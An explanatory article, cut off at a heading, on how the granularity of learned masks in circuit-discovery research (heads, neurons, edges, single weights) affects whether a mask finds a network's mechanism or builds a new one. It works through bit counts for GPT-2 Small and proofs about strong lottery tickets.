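# How mask granularity changes what a learned mask can build: attention heads, neurons, edges and individual weights

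## What a mask switches off, and what it means to find or build a computation

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per unit, that determines which units of a neural network are kept and which are removed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, use masks to look for circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for one behaviour, such as picking the right pronoun for a name. They freeze all the weights, search for a mask that removes most of the network but preserves the behaviour, and interpret what remains as the mechanism the network was already using.

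That last step can go wrong because the search keeps any mask that scores well, and with enough masks to choose from, one may join leftover parts into a mechanism that the network never used. The risk depends on what each zero or one controls, which may be an attention head, a neuron, a connection between two components or a single weight. The size of that unit is the mask's granularity, and the researcher chooses it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation graph and leaves it to the user what the nodes stand for. The base network is the frozen network that the mask is applied to, whether its weights are trained or random.

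### The residual stream

Most of the evidence on language models concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current ones. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer multiplies the current vector by a matrix of weights, computes something from the result and adds its output to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

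Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer runs several attention heads in parallel and sums their outputs. Each head moves information between positions. Its query and key weights set how much it draws on each token so far, and its value and output weights set what it copies from those tokens. An MLP layer handles each position separately. Each of its hidden neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function and writes a multiple of the result back to the stream.

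Whatever a component writes into the residual stream stays there until another component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components do this. For example, certain neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, as we would expect if they clear space in the stream.

### What one bit removes

Our example is a tiny transformer with a residual stream four numbers wide, one attention layer with two heads, and one MLP layer with three neurons. Each head is two numbers wide and has four matrices (query, key, value and output) of eight weights each. Each neuron has four incoming and four outgoing weights.

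| Unit | What disappears when one bit goes to zero | Bits in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 32 weights together; the head adds nothing to the stream | 2 |
| Neuron | 8 weights together; the MLP layer loses one of its three terms | 3 |
| Edge | one component's output, from one later component's input only | 9 |
| Weight | one multiplication inside one matrix | 88 |

The nine edges run from the token encoding to both heads, the MLP layer and the final output; from each head to the MLP layer and the final output; and from the MLP layer to the final output. Removing a head keeps its output from everything downstream. Removing the edge from that head to the MLP layer keeps it only from the MLP layer, and the final output still receives it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls edge removal the more specific intervention for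 this reason. Removing single edges takes some engineering, because an ordinary transformer adds all earlier outputs into one vector before a component reads them. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) keeps the earlier outputs in a list and computes a separate sum for each component that reads them, with one mask value per term.

If removal means setting to zero, a weight mask can do whatever a head or neuron mask can do by switching off all the weights of that head or neuron together. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) obtain head masks from their weight masks by forcing all mask bits within a head to have the same value. A weight mask can't reproduce an edge mask in the same way, because a weight in the MLP layer's input matrix reads one coordinate of the merged stream, and cutting it blocks that coordinate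 regardless of which component wrote there. Yu and colleagues therefore learn masks over weights and edges together, in a method called DiscoGP.

Head and edge masks can change the input to a remaining head, but not the function the head applies to it. A weight mask changes the function itself. For example, removing some query weights changes which tokens the head attends to, and removing some value weights changes what it copies from them.

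### Learning the mask

Trying every mask is out of the question in a network of realistic size, so researchers turn the choice into a problem for gradient descent. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, describe a version that later work on circuits adapted. Each unit i gets a real-valued score sᵢ. From the score and a random draw, the procedure computes a gate zᵢ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the unit, and a higher score makes an open gate more likely. The formula first stretches the gate's range a little beyond both ends, from −0.1 to 1.1, and then clips it back, so that many gates land on exactly 0 or exactly 1. The base network's weights never move. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to minimise

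(1/|D|) Σ E[ L(f(x; z), y) ] + λ · (1/n) Σ P(zᵢ ≠ 0)

The first sum runs over the examples (x, y) in the dataset D. The gated network's output on input x is f(x; z), the loss L measures its distance from the target y, and E averages over the random draws. The second sum runs over the n units and gives the expected share still switched on, and λ sets the penalty for keeping a unit. Cao and colleagues leave λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily over the next half and then hold it there. When training ends, a threshold turns every gate into 0 or 1.

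In one variant, Yu and colleagues also round the gates during training and compute gradients as if they had not. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies their method to models that process sound. The choice of target y matters more. Cao and colleagues used the correct labels of linguistic tasks and trained a small classifier on top of the masked network. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) dropped the classifier and trained the mask so that the masked network's output probabilities would match the full network's. This ties the mask more closely to the base network, but only at the output, because neither version of the loss has a term for the internal computation.

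### What takes a removed unit's place

So far "off" has meant zero, but a removed unit's output can be replaced with other values. The replacement is called the ablation value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual choices: zero; the unit's average output over a dataset; its output on another, randomly drawn input; or its output on a copy of the same input in which only the detail that matters for the task has been changed. The paper adds another option, a constant fitted to minimize the performance the network loses without the unit.

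Li and Janson separate two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information that later components use, and it may also insert false information, so that later components respond as if to a different input or enter states that never came up in training. They measured both on a standard test for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the fitted constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did and 33.0% of the damage that the average did. All of these replacements withhold the same information about the input, so the extra damage from zero and the average must come from false information.

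Yu and colleagues nevertheless defend zero as the strictest test, arguing that the alternatives leave traces of the original information. They have a point. Miller and colleagues explain that an average or a value from a similar input keeps everything that is constant across the dataset, such as generic sentence grammar, and removes only what varies. The ablation value therefore changes what the surviving circuit has to do.

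Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that with zeros or averages, pruning "might simply learn a new solution" instead of uncovering the one the network uses. To prevent this, they take their replacement values from altered inputs. Their warning explains the design but does not measure how often other replacement values mislead a search. Fitted constants raise a separate worry because the search can then tune real numbers as well as the bits of the mask.

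### Isolating, exposing and building

A network of five neurons can show how differently successful masks should be interpreted. It has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum is a + b − 1 for neuron 1, where −1 is the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. It is a − b for neurons 2 and 3, and b − a for neurons 4 and 5. The network's output adds neurons 1, 2 and 4 and subtracts neurons 3 and 5. A removed neuron outputs 0.

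| a, b | Neuron 1 | Neurons 2 and 3, each | Neurons 4 and 5, each | Output, whole network | Output, only 1 kept | Output, only 2 kept | Output, 2 and 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The full network detects when both inputs are on. A mask that keeps only neuron 1 *isolates* this computation, because neuron 1 also produces the output in the full network. Neuron 2 detects "a without b" in the full network too, but neuron 3 cancels it, so a mask that keeps only neuron 2 *exposes* that computation. The mask that keeps neurons 2 and 4 *builds* a new computation. The masked network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on, which neither the full network's output nor any of its neurons computed.

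A researcher who searched for any of these three functions would find a small circuit with a perfect score. Papers often report such scores as "faithfulness". In the stricter sense that matters here, a circuit is faithful only to the extent that it computes the behaviour the way the whole network does, and matching the network's output cannot establish that.

Cancellation like that between neurons 2 and 3 occurs in language models. In the task with Mary and John, some parts of a model raise the score of the repeated name, and *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies heads that lower it again. Conmy and colleagues found that searches failed to recover heads that work against the right answer when they rewarded circuits for scoring the right name further above the wrong one. This is expected, because the circuit scores better without those heads.

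*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) reports a related effect. Zeroing at most three heads, chosen on separate data, raised the arithmetic accuracy of SmolLM3, a small language model, from 70.4% to 83.5%. The paper also gives a toy model of how training could lead to this. Two tasks share an input feature that one task needs and the other should ignore. Gradient descent stores a compromise in a single head, and removing that head helps one task but hurts the other. Exposure would explain the arithmetic gain, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that ablation does not reveal what the removed heads computed.

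One can argue that exposing a computation counts as finding it, since the trained component performs that computation on every input. The objection is that the network's output does not depend on the computation, so it explains nothing about the behaviour. Researchers have had a similar dispute over interventions that copy part of a network's internal state from one input to another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, gives a three-neuron example in which such a copy acts through a normally dormant neuron and moves the output exactly as a change to the working neuron would. Makelov and colleagues also applied the idea to a real language model, but Wu and colleagues dispute that a dormant pathway explains that case.

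*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) recounts the dispute and attributes much of the trouble to the training objective. When a method learns which part of the state to copy, copying that part often moves the output further than copying the entire state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, this happens exactly when the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction. Objectives that reward a larger effect favour such parts, and most of the excess disappeared when the objective was instead to match the effect the network itself produces. Their results concern learned directions in the state, so their numbers are not estimates for masks, but training a mask only to raise a task score similarly favours dropping components that lower the score.

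The line between exposing and building a computation is not sharp either. Neurons 2 and 4 could be counted as a single part whose joint output was present all along and merely cancelled by neurons 3 and 5, and the arithmetic doesn't determine whether an arbitrary pair counts as a part. A mask over weights can give a clearer case of building. If it keeps only neuron 1 and removes that neuron's −1 weight, the output becomes the number of inputs that are on: 0, 1 or 2. No mask over the five neurons can do this, because when both inputs are on, neuron 1 gives 1 and the others give 0, so no selection of neurons can reach 2. The counter was therefore not already in the network, however the original neurons are grouped.

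Constructive capacity is the range of functions that masks of a given granularity can produce and that the base network does not already compute. The term concerns building a computation and leaves aside the dispute over exposing one. Using coarse masks to limit constructive capacity has a drawback. Haider and colleagues point out that a single head often mixes unrelated functions and that a behaviour may run through a few neurons, in which case a head mask must keep a great deal that is unrelated to the behaviour. Researchers therefore have good reason to want small units, even though masks over individual weights can extract working networks from random weights that contain no mechanism to find. Such masks are known as supermasks. Researchers need to know how fast constructive capacity grows as the unit shrinks from a head to a weight.

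## How many choices each kind of mask offers

The simplest limit on constructive capacity comes from counting masks. If each of n units is either kept or removed, there are 2ⁿ possible masks. The base network's weights are fixed, so each mask gives one function, and the masks give at most 2ⁿ functions in total. So n is the number of bits available at that granularity.

The number of possible masks limits how many labels a mask can memorise. If m examples are each labelled 0 or 1 at random, there are 2ᵐ possible labellings. The 2ⁿ masks over n units can match at most 2ⁿ of these, so they can fit arbitrary labels on at most n examples. With n + 10 examples, they can fit at most one labelling in 1,024. If a mask may get a tenth of the labels wrong, the limit rises to about 1.9n examples.

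The five-neuron network of the previous section has 32 masks, few enough to check them all. With both inputs off, the output is always 0. With only a on, it is −1, 0 or 1, depending on which of neurons 2 and 3 remain, and neurons 4 and 5 do the same for b. With both inputs on, the output is 1 if neuron 1 remains and 0 otherwise. The 32 masks therefore produce 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 different functions. If any output above ½ counts as the label 1, these functions give only 8 labellings, so the five mask bits allow a free choice of label for just the three inputs with a, b or both on.

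### The counts for GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP of 3,072 neurons. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions. The weight count below leaves out the token embeddings and biases.

| Unit | Weights that one bit removes | Available bits | Size of the mask as a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 196,608 | 144 | 18 bytes |
| Neuron in an MLP layer | 1,536 | 36,864 | 4.6 kilobytes |
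| Edge | none; it cuts one connection | 32,491 | 4.1 kilobytes |
| Weight | 1 | 84,934,656 | 10.6 megabytes |

Studies that mask heads often mask whole MLP layers too, which brings the 144 bits to 156.

The edge count depends on how the researcher draws the graph. Conmy and colleagues give a round 32,000, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) gives 32,491. The exact figure follows if each head has separate query, key and value inputs, and each of these can read the token encoding and every head and MLP layer in earlier layers. These inputs account for 31,320 edges. The MLP layers, which also read the heads of their own layer, add 1,014, and the final output adds 157. With one merged input per head, the total would be 11,611. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position. On one set of prompts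 like the one about Mary and John, this gives GPT-2 Small about 593,000 edges on average, and longer prompts would add more.

Edges also multiply faster than heads as models grow, because the number of edges rises with the square of the number of nodes. CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, has 1,600 heads, about 11 times as many as GPT-2 Small. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3,872,820 edges in it, about 119 times as many as in GPT-2 Small.

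These numbers matter because circuit searches often use few examples. Bhaskar and colleagues learned edge masks for the Mary-and-John task from 200 training examples. A mask over 144 heads has too few settings to fit every possible set of 200 yes-or-no answers. A mask over 32,491 edges has enough settings that counting alone doesn't rule this out, and a mask over weights has far more.

### Masks that keep only a few units

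Circuits are small, so most of the 2ⁿ masks never come into question. If exactly k of n units stay, the number of candidates is C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!), and naming one of them takes log₂ C(n, k) bits. This is the mask description length. When n is large it is close to n·H(k/n), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Keeping 2 units out of 10 leaves 45 possible masks, or 5.5 bits, while the approximation gives 7.2 bits. For 10 out of 100, the exact value is 44.0 bits and the approximation gives 46.9, so the relative error shrinks quickly. If k isn't fixed in advance, specifying it adds at most log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 15 for the edges of GPT-2 Small.

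A sparser mask takes more bits per kept unit to specify, because each kept unit has more possible positions. When k is a small share of n, the number of bits per kept unit is roughly log₂(n/k) + 1.44. An edge mask that keeps 1% of GPT-2 Small's edges (325) takes about 2,620 bits, or 8 per edge. The section on circuits found in language models gives the bits per edge for published circuits.

Sparsity restricts a weight mask much less. Specifying which 1% of the weights to keep still takes about 6.9 million bits, over 200 times the number needed for an edge mask that can keep any number of edges.

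### Which masks contain which

Comparing counts is safest when every mask of one kind is also a mask of the other. If removal means setting to zero, every head mask and every neuron mask is also a weight mask, as the previous section explained, so weight masks have at least as much constructive capacity as either. Cao and colleagues built a nested series of masks, with nine block sizes between an entire weight matrix and a single weight. For a 768-by-768 matrix, the masks range from 1 bit to 589,824 bits. Each step splits the blocks of the previous step, so a finer mask can always reproduce a coarser one.

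An edge mask can reproduce any head mask, because cutting all the edges that leave a head removes the head. Weight masks generally can't reproduce every edge mask, because each component reads from a residual stream in which earlier outputs have already been summed. A weight mask can hide one head's output from a single later reader only if that output occupies coordinates that no other component writes to.

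In GPT-2 Small, a neuron mask has 36,864 bits and an edge mask has a similar number, 32,491, but neither kind can make every change the other can. An edge mask can change the input to an entire MLP layer, while a neuron mask changes which neurons contribute to the layer's output. The totals therefore do not show which kind can build more.

Adding entries to a mask doesn't always increase the number of functions it can build. Bhaskar and colleagues found that their search had trouble reaching very sparse circuits with edge masks alone, so they added one gate per node and kept an edge only if both its own gate and the gate of the node it leaves were open. The node gates made the search easier, but edge masks alone could already represent every circuit that the combined gates can.

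### Why the count is only a ceiling

Different masks often give the same function, as in the small network, where 32 masks give 18 functions. Real searches also appear to use few of the available choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* examined 330 circuits in GPT-2 Small, found by searches with different settings, for a task in which the model must continue a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Of the 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any of the circuits, and only 7 appeared in more than 80% of them. Describing any one of these circuits as a selection from the 464 edges takes at most 464 bits. However, the model can already do this task, and a search for something it cannot do might use a wider range of edges.

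Knowing which function a network computes is also not enough to determine how the network computes it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists 56 logic formulas for XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Four of the 56 could be mapped onto the same small neural network.

A more serious limitation is that a few bits can select a very complex behaviour if the base network supplies it. If a network had two separate halves, one that translates French and one that plays chess, a single bit could remove the chess half and leave a translator. The number of bits in the mask therefore doesn't measure how complex translation is. Cao and colleagues report a milder case in BERT, an early language model from Google. With one bit for each of 72 weight matrices, their masks still reached high accuracy at labelling parts of speech and identifying which words depend on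 which others.

A behaviour's description length given the network is the number of bits in the shortest mask that produces it. If this is far below the number of bits needed to describe the behaviour from scratch, the network must have supplied the rest. But a long mask doesn't show that the mask built the behaviour, because the mask may be long only because it deletes a lot. If GPT-2 Small had a mechanism made of 1,000 scattered weights, specifying those weights would take about 17,800 bits, even though the mask would build nothing.

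There are proofs that a mask with ample bits can still fail to produce a simple target. The rule behind the Mary-and-John task fits in a sentence, so a mask of several thousand bits could in principle encode it, but it may not be possible to build that rule from the frozen weights.

The labelling bound also can't serve as a significance test, because the labels of a real task are not random. A head mask's 144 bits are too few to store 10,000 random labels, but a mask that fits 10,000 real ones hasn't necessarily found something the network learned. If the right answer were always 1, for example, a single mask with a constant output could fit any number of examples in almost any network. Other regular tasks may also be easy to fit for reasons unrelated to what the network learned, and researchers need a comparison network to check.

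### How much a mask learns from its data

A mask with 85 million entries need not hold 85 million bits about the task. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, count only the information that the mask takes from the data. Their subject is the pruning of networks that will then be trained. Such a network contains small subnetworks, known as lottery tickets, that can be trained to the accuracy of the whole, but researchers have mostly failed to find them without first training the large network. Kumar and colleagues propose an explanation in terms of an effective parameter count:

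p_eff ≈ I(mask; data) + number of weights kept,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the mask reduces uncertainty about the data. It can't exceed log₂ C(n, k). It also can't exceed the information in the data, so a mask trained on 200 yes-or-no labels holds at most 200 bits about those labels given the inputs, however many entries it has.

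The paper's main theorem covers functions that fit noisy training data with an error below the noise level. Given m examples with d input dimensions and p_eff effective parameters, such a function must have a slope of at least about √(m·d / p_eff) somewhere, ignoring constants. A smooth fit therefore needs about m·d effective parameters. A network with few remaining weights can reach that number only if its mask depends heavily on the data, and a mask chosen before training depends on the data only slightly.

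The theorem allows for weights that change after the mask is chosen. In its version for finitely many functions, the second term of p_eff is the average log₂ of the number of weight settings still possible under the chosen mask. A frozen base network allows only one setting, so this term is zero and only the mask's information remains. Kumar and colleagues point out that even a brute-force search, which tries every mask on the data and keeps the best without changing any weights, gives the mask high mutual information with the data.

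They also construct a random network in which a mask over neurons memorises a dataset. The network has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and the data are m random points in d dimensions with random labels. The layer is so wide that, for each point, some neuron has incoming weights that almost match it by chance. A fixed threshold keeps that neuron silent on all the other points. The mask keeps only these m neurons, yet it carries on the order of m·d bits about the data. Because the random network had learned nothing, the mask builds the memorised solution rather than finding one already there.

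The construction keeps one neuron per point, so the number of neurons must grow exponentially with d. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small takes 768 numbers as input and has 3,072 neurons, so it is far too narrow for this construction. The example shows what neuron masks can do in principle and is not an estimate for real models.

The experiments in *No Free Prune* are small. In one, networks had to memorise 30 random points with random labels. Subnetworks found by repeatedly training and pruning memorised more points than equally sparse ones selected before training. The surviving weights were also trained, so the result doesn't isolate the mask's contribution. In another, Kumar and colleagues used networks with only 21 parameters so that they could estimate the mutual information directly. For a given mask size, 21 parameters allow at most 352,716 masks, or 18.4 bits. The estimates did not change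 between 1,000 and 32,000 samples, so Kumar and colleagues infer that the pruning methods produced far fewer distinct masks. They have little confidence that networks this small are representative.

For circuits, Kumar and colleagues' side result on generalisation may be more useful than their main theorem. The theorem requires a model to fit its training data below the noise level, and they acknowledge that this condition does not apply to language models that see each training example once. The side result uses VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity, which is the largest number of examples that a family of functions can label in every possible way. Kumar and colleagues show that if someone uses data to choose among families of VC dimension v, the gap between training error and error on new data behaves roughly as if the dimension were v + I, where I is the information the choice carries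 about the data. With a frozen network, each mask is a family of one function, so v is zero. A mask that carries few bits of information about its training examples must therefore do about as well on new examples as on those.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested their Mary-and-John masks on 36,084 examples that the search had not seen. A good score on those examples rules out mere memorisation of the 200 training answers, but the search could still have built a new mechanism, because a new mechanism can also generalise perfectly. For example, the mask that keeps neurons 2 and 4 in the small network is right on every possible input.

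### Capacity that the mask bits leave out

All these counts assume that only the mask is fitted to the task, but often other parameters are too. Cao and colleagues, for example, used a trained classifier with their 72-bit masks. For part-of-speech tagging, the classifier is a linear layer that maps 768 numbers to one score per tag, so the 17 tags of the universal set require 13,056 trained weights. Cao and colleagues count between 1 and 32 bits per trained number for a rival method, a small MLP trained on top of the frozen model. At the same rate, their classifier would add between 13,056 and 417,792 bits. Both methods use the same classifier, so the comparison between them is fair, but the 72-bit count leaves out the classifier weights that the behaviour also depends on.

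Gates left between 0 and 1 also give a mask more choices. In the small network, a binary mask can only make the output −1, 0 or 1 when only a is on. With neuron 2 fully open and neuron 3 half open, the output is ½, and varying the two gates can produce any value from −1 to 1. The limit of 2ⁿ functions no longer holds. Storing each gate to eight bits of precision would turn the 32,491 bits of an edge mask into about 260,000. Most of the methods described so far avoid this by rounding the gates at the end, and *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) does the same with a mask over single weights. The 2ⁿ limit applies to a reported score only if the researchers measured the score after rounding.

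Trying many search settings and keeping the best result is also a choice that the mask doesn't record, but it is a small one. Picking the best of 330 runs adds at most 8.4 bits.

Fitted ablation constants add many more choices. To find circuits, Li and Janson fit one constant per node by gradient descent while learning the edge mask, and every removed edge from that node passes on the same constant. If each constant is as wide as the residual stream, the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small add 119,808 fitted numbers, between three and four times the number of edges to mask. A constant holds no information about the current input, but it can change what a later component does with that input. For example, neuron 1 in the small network computes a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative, so it copies a when b is replaced with the constant 1 and always outputs 0 when b is replaced with 0.

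The constants clearly help. On the Mary-and-John task with 1,000 edges kept, the best circuit with fitted constants had 32% lower loss than the best one with values from altered inputs, and 62% lower than the best one with averages. Li and Janson attribute the gain to the removal of false information, and support this by comparing circuits found by search with one that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. With fitted constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss than the hand-made one. With the other replacement values, searches found circuits that had fewer edges than the hand-made one and 84–85% lower loss. This is decent evidence that the constants do not mainly favour odd selections of edges. But the constants were fitted for the hand-made circuit too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much they help by avoiding damage and how much by adding function.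 A more direct check would be to fit the same constants in a reset network, a copy of the model with its trained weights randomised, because any gain in task performance there could not come from a mechanism the model had learned.

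## Proofs that masks over weights can build any network

The counts in the previous section only set an upper limit on what a mask could build. A series of theorems shows that masks over single weights can achieve much of this capacity. Masking a large enough random, untrained network can produce a close copy of any smaller network of a given shape. Researchers call a subnetwork that works without training a strong lottery ticket, whereas the lottery tickets in the previous section still need training.

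### One random path for each half of a weight

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The network they want to copy, called the target, has l layers, d inputs and n neurons in each hidden layer. Its neurons, like those in the five-neuron network, are ReLUs, which turn negative sums into 0. No weight matrix of the target may lengthen a vector, and no weight in a layer with m inputs may be larger than 1/√m in size. The base network has 2l layers, and its weights are drawn independently from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1.

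Their Theorem 2.1 states that if the base network is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a single weight mask that keeps the masked network's output within ε of the target's on every input vector of length at most 1. The necessary width is polynomial in d, n, l, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

The proof begins with a single target weight w that multiplies an input x. If σ(a) stands for the ReLU function, any number a equals σ(a) − σ(−a), so

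w·x = σ(w·x) − σ(−w·x).

A path from x through one hidden neuron to the output contributes u·σ(v·x), where v is the weight into the neuron and u is the weight out of it. The mask must therefore keep one path with v close to w and u close to 1 for the first half of the formula, and another with v close to −w and u close to −1 for the second half. Suppose w is 0.3. A path with v = 0.32 and u = 0.97 turns an input of 1 into 0.310 and outputs 0 for negative inputs. A path with v = −0.31 and u = −0.95 turns an input of −1 into −0.295 and outputs 0 for positive inputs. Added together, the two paths approximately multiply the input by 0.3.

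With enough hidden neurons, both paths will exist by chance. The simplest version of the argument requires (4/ε²)·ln(2/δ) neurons for an error of at most 2ε. For an error of 0.01 and a 99% chance of success, that is about 850,000 neurons for one target weight. Only the product of u and v has to be right, and Malach and colleagues use this in their proof sketch to reduce the number to the order of 1/ε.

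To copy a neuron with d inputs, the mask keeps two such paths for each input, accurate enough that the d errors add up to no more than ε. Copying a whole layer this way takes two layers of the base network, so the base network is twice as deep as the target. The proof needs masks over single weights because the mask has to keep one weight into a hidden neuron and cut all the others. Masks over whole neurons can't do this, and the same paper proves that they are much weaker.

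The number of weights the finished mask keeps is within a constant factor of the number in the target, no matter how large the base network is. Specifying one path out of 850,000 takes 19.7 bits, which is more than enough to encode one target weight to within 0.01. Sparsity therefore doesn't prevent a weight mask from building a network, and a search that penalises every kept weight could still, in principle, build a small circuit.

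### Sums of random weights

This method is wasteful, because it waits for a single random path that happens to have the right strength. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM*, let several paths add up to it instead. Take the random numbers 0.83, −0.41, 0.27, −0.12 and 0.56, and a target weight of 0.30. The closest single number is 0.27, but the first, second and fourth sum to exactly the target:

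0.83 − 0.41 − 0.12 = 0.30.

The five numbers have 32 subsets, and every target from −0.5 to 0.5 is within 0.075 of one of their sums. If the mask can keep at most one number, some targets are 0.145 from the nearest available value. The gap grows quickly with more numbers, because each extra number doubles the number of subsets but adds only one option for a mask that keeps at most one. Getting within ε of any target takes on the order of 1/ε candidates if the mask keeps one of them, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if it can keep any subset.

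George Lueker proved the result about subsets in 1998. If n is at least C·log(2/min(ε, δ)) for some constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, n random numbers between −1 and 1 have a subset sum within ε of every target from −0.5 to 0.5. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, give a version of the proof for whole numbers between −M and M, which shows where the logarithm comes from. A target is reachable if some subset of the numbers drawn so far adds up to it. If a target t is reachable, drawing a new number x makes t + x reachable too. While no more than half of the targets are reachable, each draw raises the expected number of reachable targets by at least an eighth. Reaching half of the targets therefore takes a number of draws proportional to log M, and the rest then become reachable quickly too.

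In a ReLU network, the candidates are the products u·v along random paths. Paths with positive v handle positive inputs, paths with negative v handle negative ones, and the mask picks a subset of each. The products aren't uniformly distributed, but they behave as if about 35% of them were, so the theorem still holds with a larger constant.

To copy a whole layer this way, Pensia and colleagues reuse the same hidden neurons for all the target weights that share an input. For a target layer with d inputs and d neurons, they divide the hidden layer of the base network into d blocks, and the mask cuts the incoming weights so that each block receives only one input. Each neuron in the next layer has its own weights from every block, so the mask can keep a different subset of connections for each neuron. Up to a constant factor, log(d/ε) candidates per target weight are enough.

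For a target with l layers of width d, the base network needs 2l layers and a width of d·log(d²l/min(ε, δ)), up to a constant. Pensia and colleagues put the width in the earlier proof at about d⁵l²/ε². Their theorem is also stronger because, with probability at least 1 − δ, a single random network has a suitable mask for every target of the given shape, so the mask alone determines which target it approximates.

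Pensia and colleagues tried the subset sums on a two-layer network that classifies handwritten digits with 97.19% accuracy. For each of its 397,000 weights, they drew about 21 random numbers and had a solver find the subset whose sum was closest to the weight. The copy had the same accuracy. It kept 3,725,871 random numbers, or 9.4 per weight, presumably because a typical subset leaves out about half of its candidates. The solver took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The experiment tests the arithmetic more than masking, since they replaced each weight separately and adjusted the range of the random numbers to the target.

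### What one bit per weight can buy

A counting argument shows that no better proof could reduce the number of candidates much further. Take as targets all d × d matrices that never lengthen a vector. Pensia and colleagues show that at least (1/2ε)^(d²) of them are so different that no single masked network can be within ε of two. A base network with m weights has at most 2ᵐ masks. If it is to have at least an even chance of containing any given target, m must be greater than

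d²·log₂(1/2ε) − 1.

With ε = 0.01, this is about 5.6 base weights per target weight. The argument works for any distribution of the base weights, so the limit also applies to masks over a trained network. For networks of constant depth, the limit matches the theorem up to constants and a term that grows with log d.

Kumar and Natale (2025), in *Quantization vs Pruning*, simplify the comparison by restricting all weights to a grid, as computers do. A grid from −1 to 1 in steps of s has 2/s + 1 values. For masks over one base network to produce every d × d matrix on the grid exactly, the base network needs at least d²·log₂(2/s + 1) weights. With steps of 1/128, the grid has 257 values, so the base network needs at least about 8 weights per target weight. They also prove that a random network can reproduce the target network exactly if it is wider by a factor proportional to log₂(1/s) and its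 weights can first be rounded to a suitable precision.

This second guarantee is weak because its bound on the chance of failure for one weight falls only as b^(−1/7), where b is the number of bits of precision. The bound for the whole network multiplies this by the number of target weights. If the unstated constant were 1, a target with 1,000 weights would need more than 10²¹ bits of precision before the theorem guaranteed anything. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale prove a stronger result, in which the failure probability falls exponentially with the number of candidates per weight. Their theorem also allows approximate copies and includes the earlier results for exact and continuous weights as limiting cases.

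The constant seems to be small in practice. Kumar and Natale cite a sharp threshold for the closely related problem of splitting n random whole numbers up to M into two groups whose sums differ by a given amount. Exact solutions are plentiful when n is above log₂ M and vanish below that. In experiments by Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, exact subset sums appeared once n reached about 1.5·log M. If they mean the natural logarithm, this is 1.04·log₂ M, very close to the threshold.

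We can estimate the capacity of a weight mask by counting bits. The mask stores one bit for each base weight. Fixing a number between −1 and 1 to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, because the range divides into 1/ε intervals of width 2ε. A random network of m weights can therefore contain an arbitrary target of about m / log₂(1/ε) weights, up to a constant factor. At a precision of 0.01, the divisor is 6.6. A larger target needs a larger divisor, because the errors of its weights add up and each weight must be more precise, but the divisor grows only with the logarithm of the target's size.

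By the same count, the 85 million bits of a weight mask on GPT-2 Small could specify at most 12.8 million numbers to within 0.01. An edge mask could specify at most 4,890, a mask over MLP neurons 5,548 and a head mask 21. The theorems show that a weight mask can get within a moderate factor of its limit if the base network is random and has the right shape, but they don't cover the coarser masks.

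### Random attention heads

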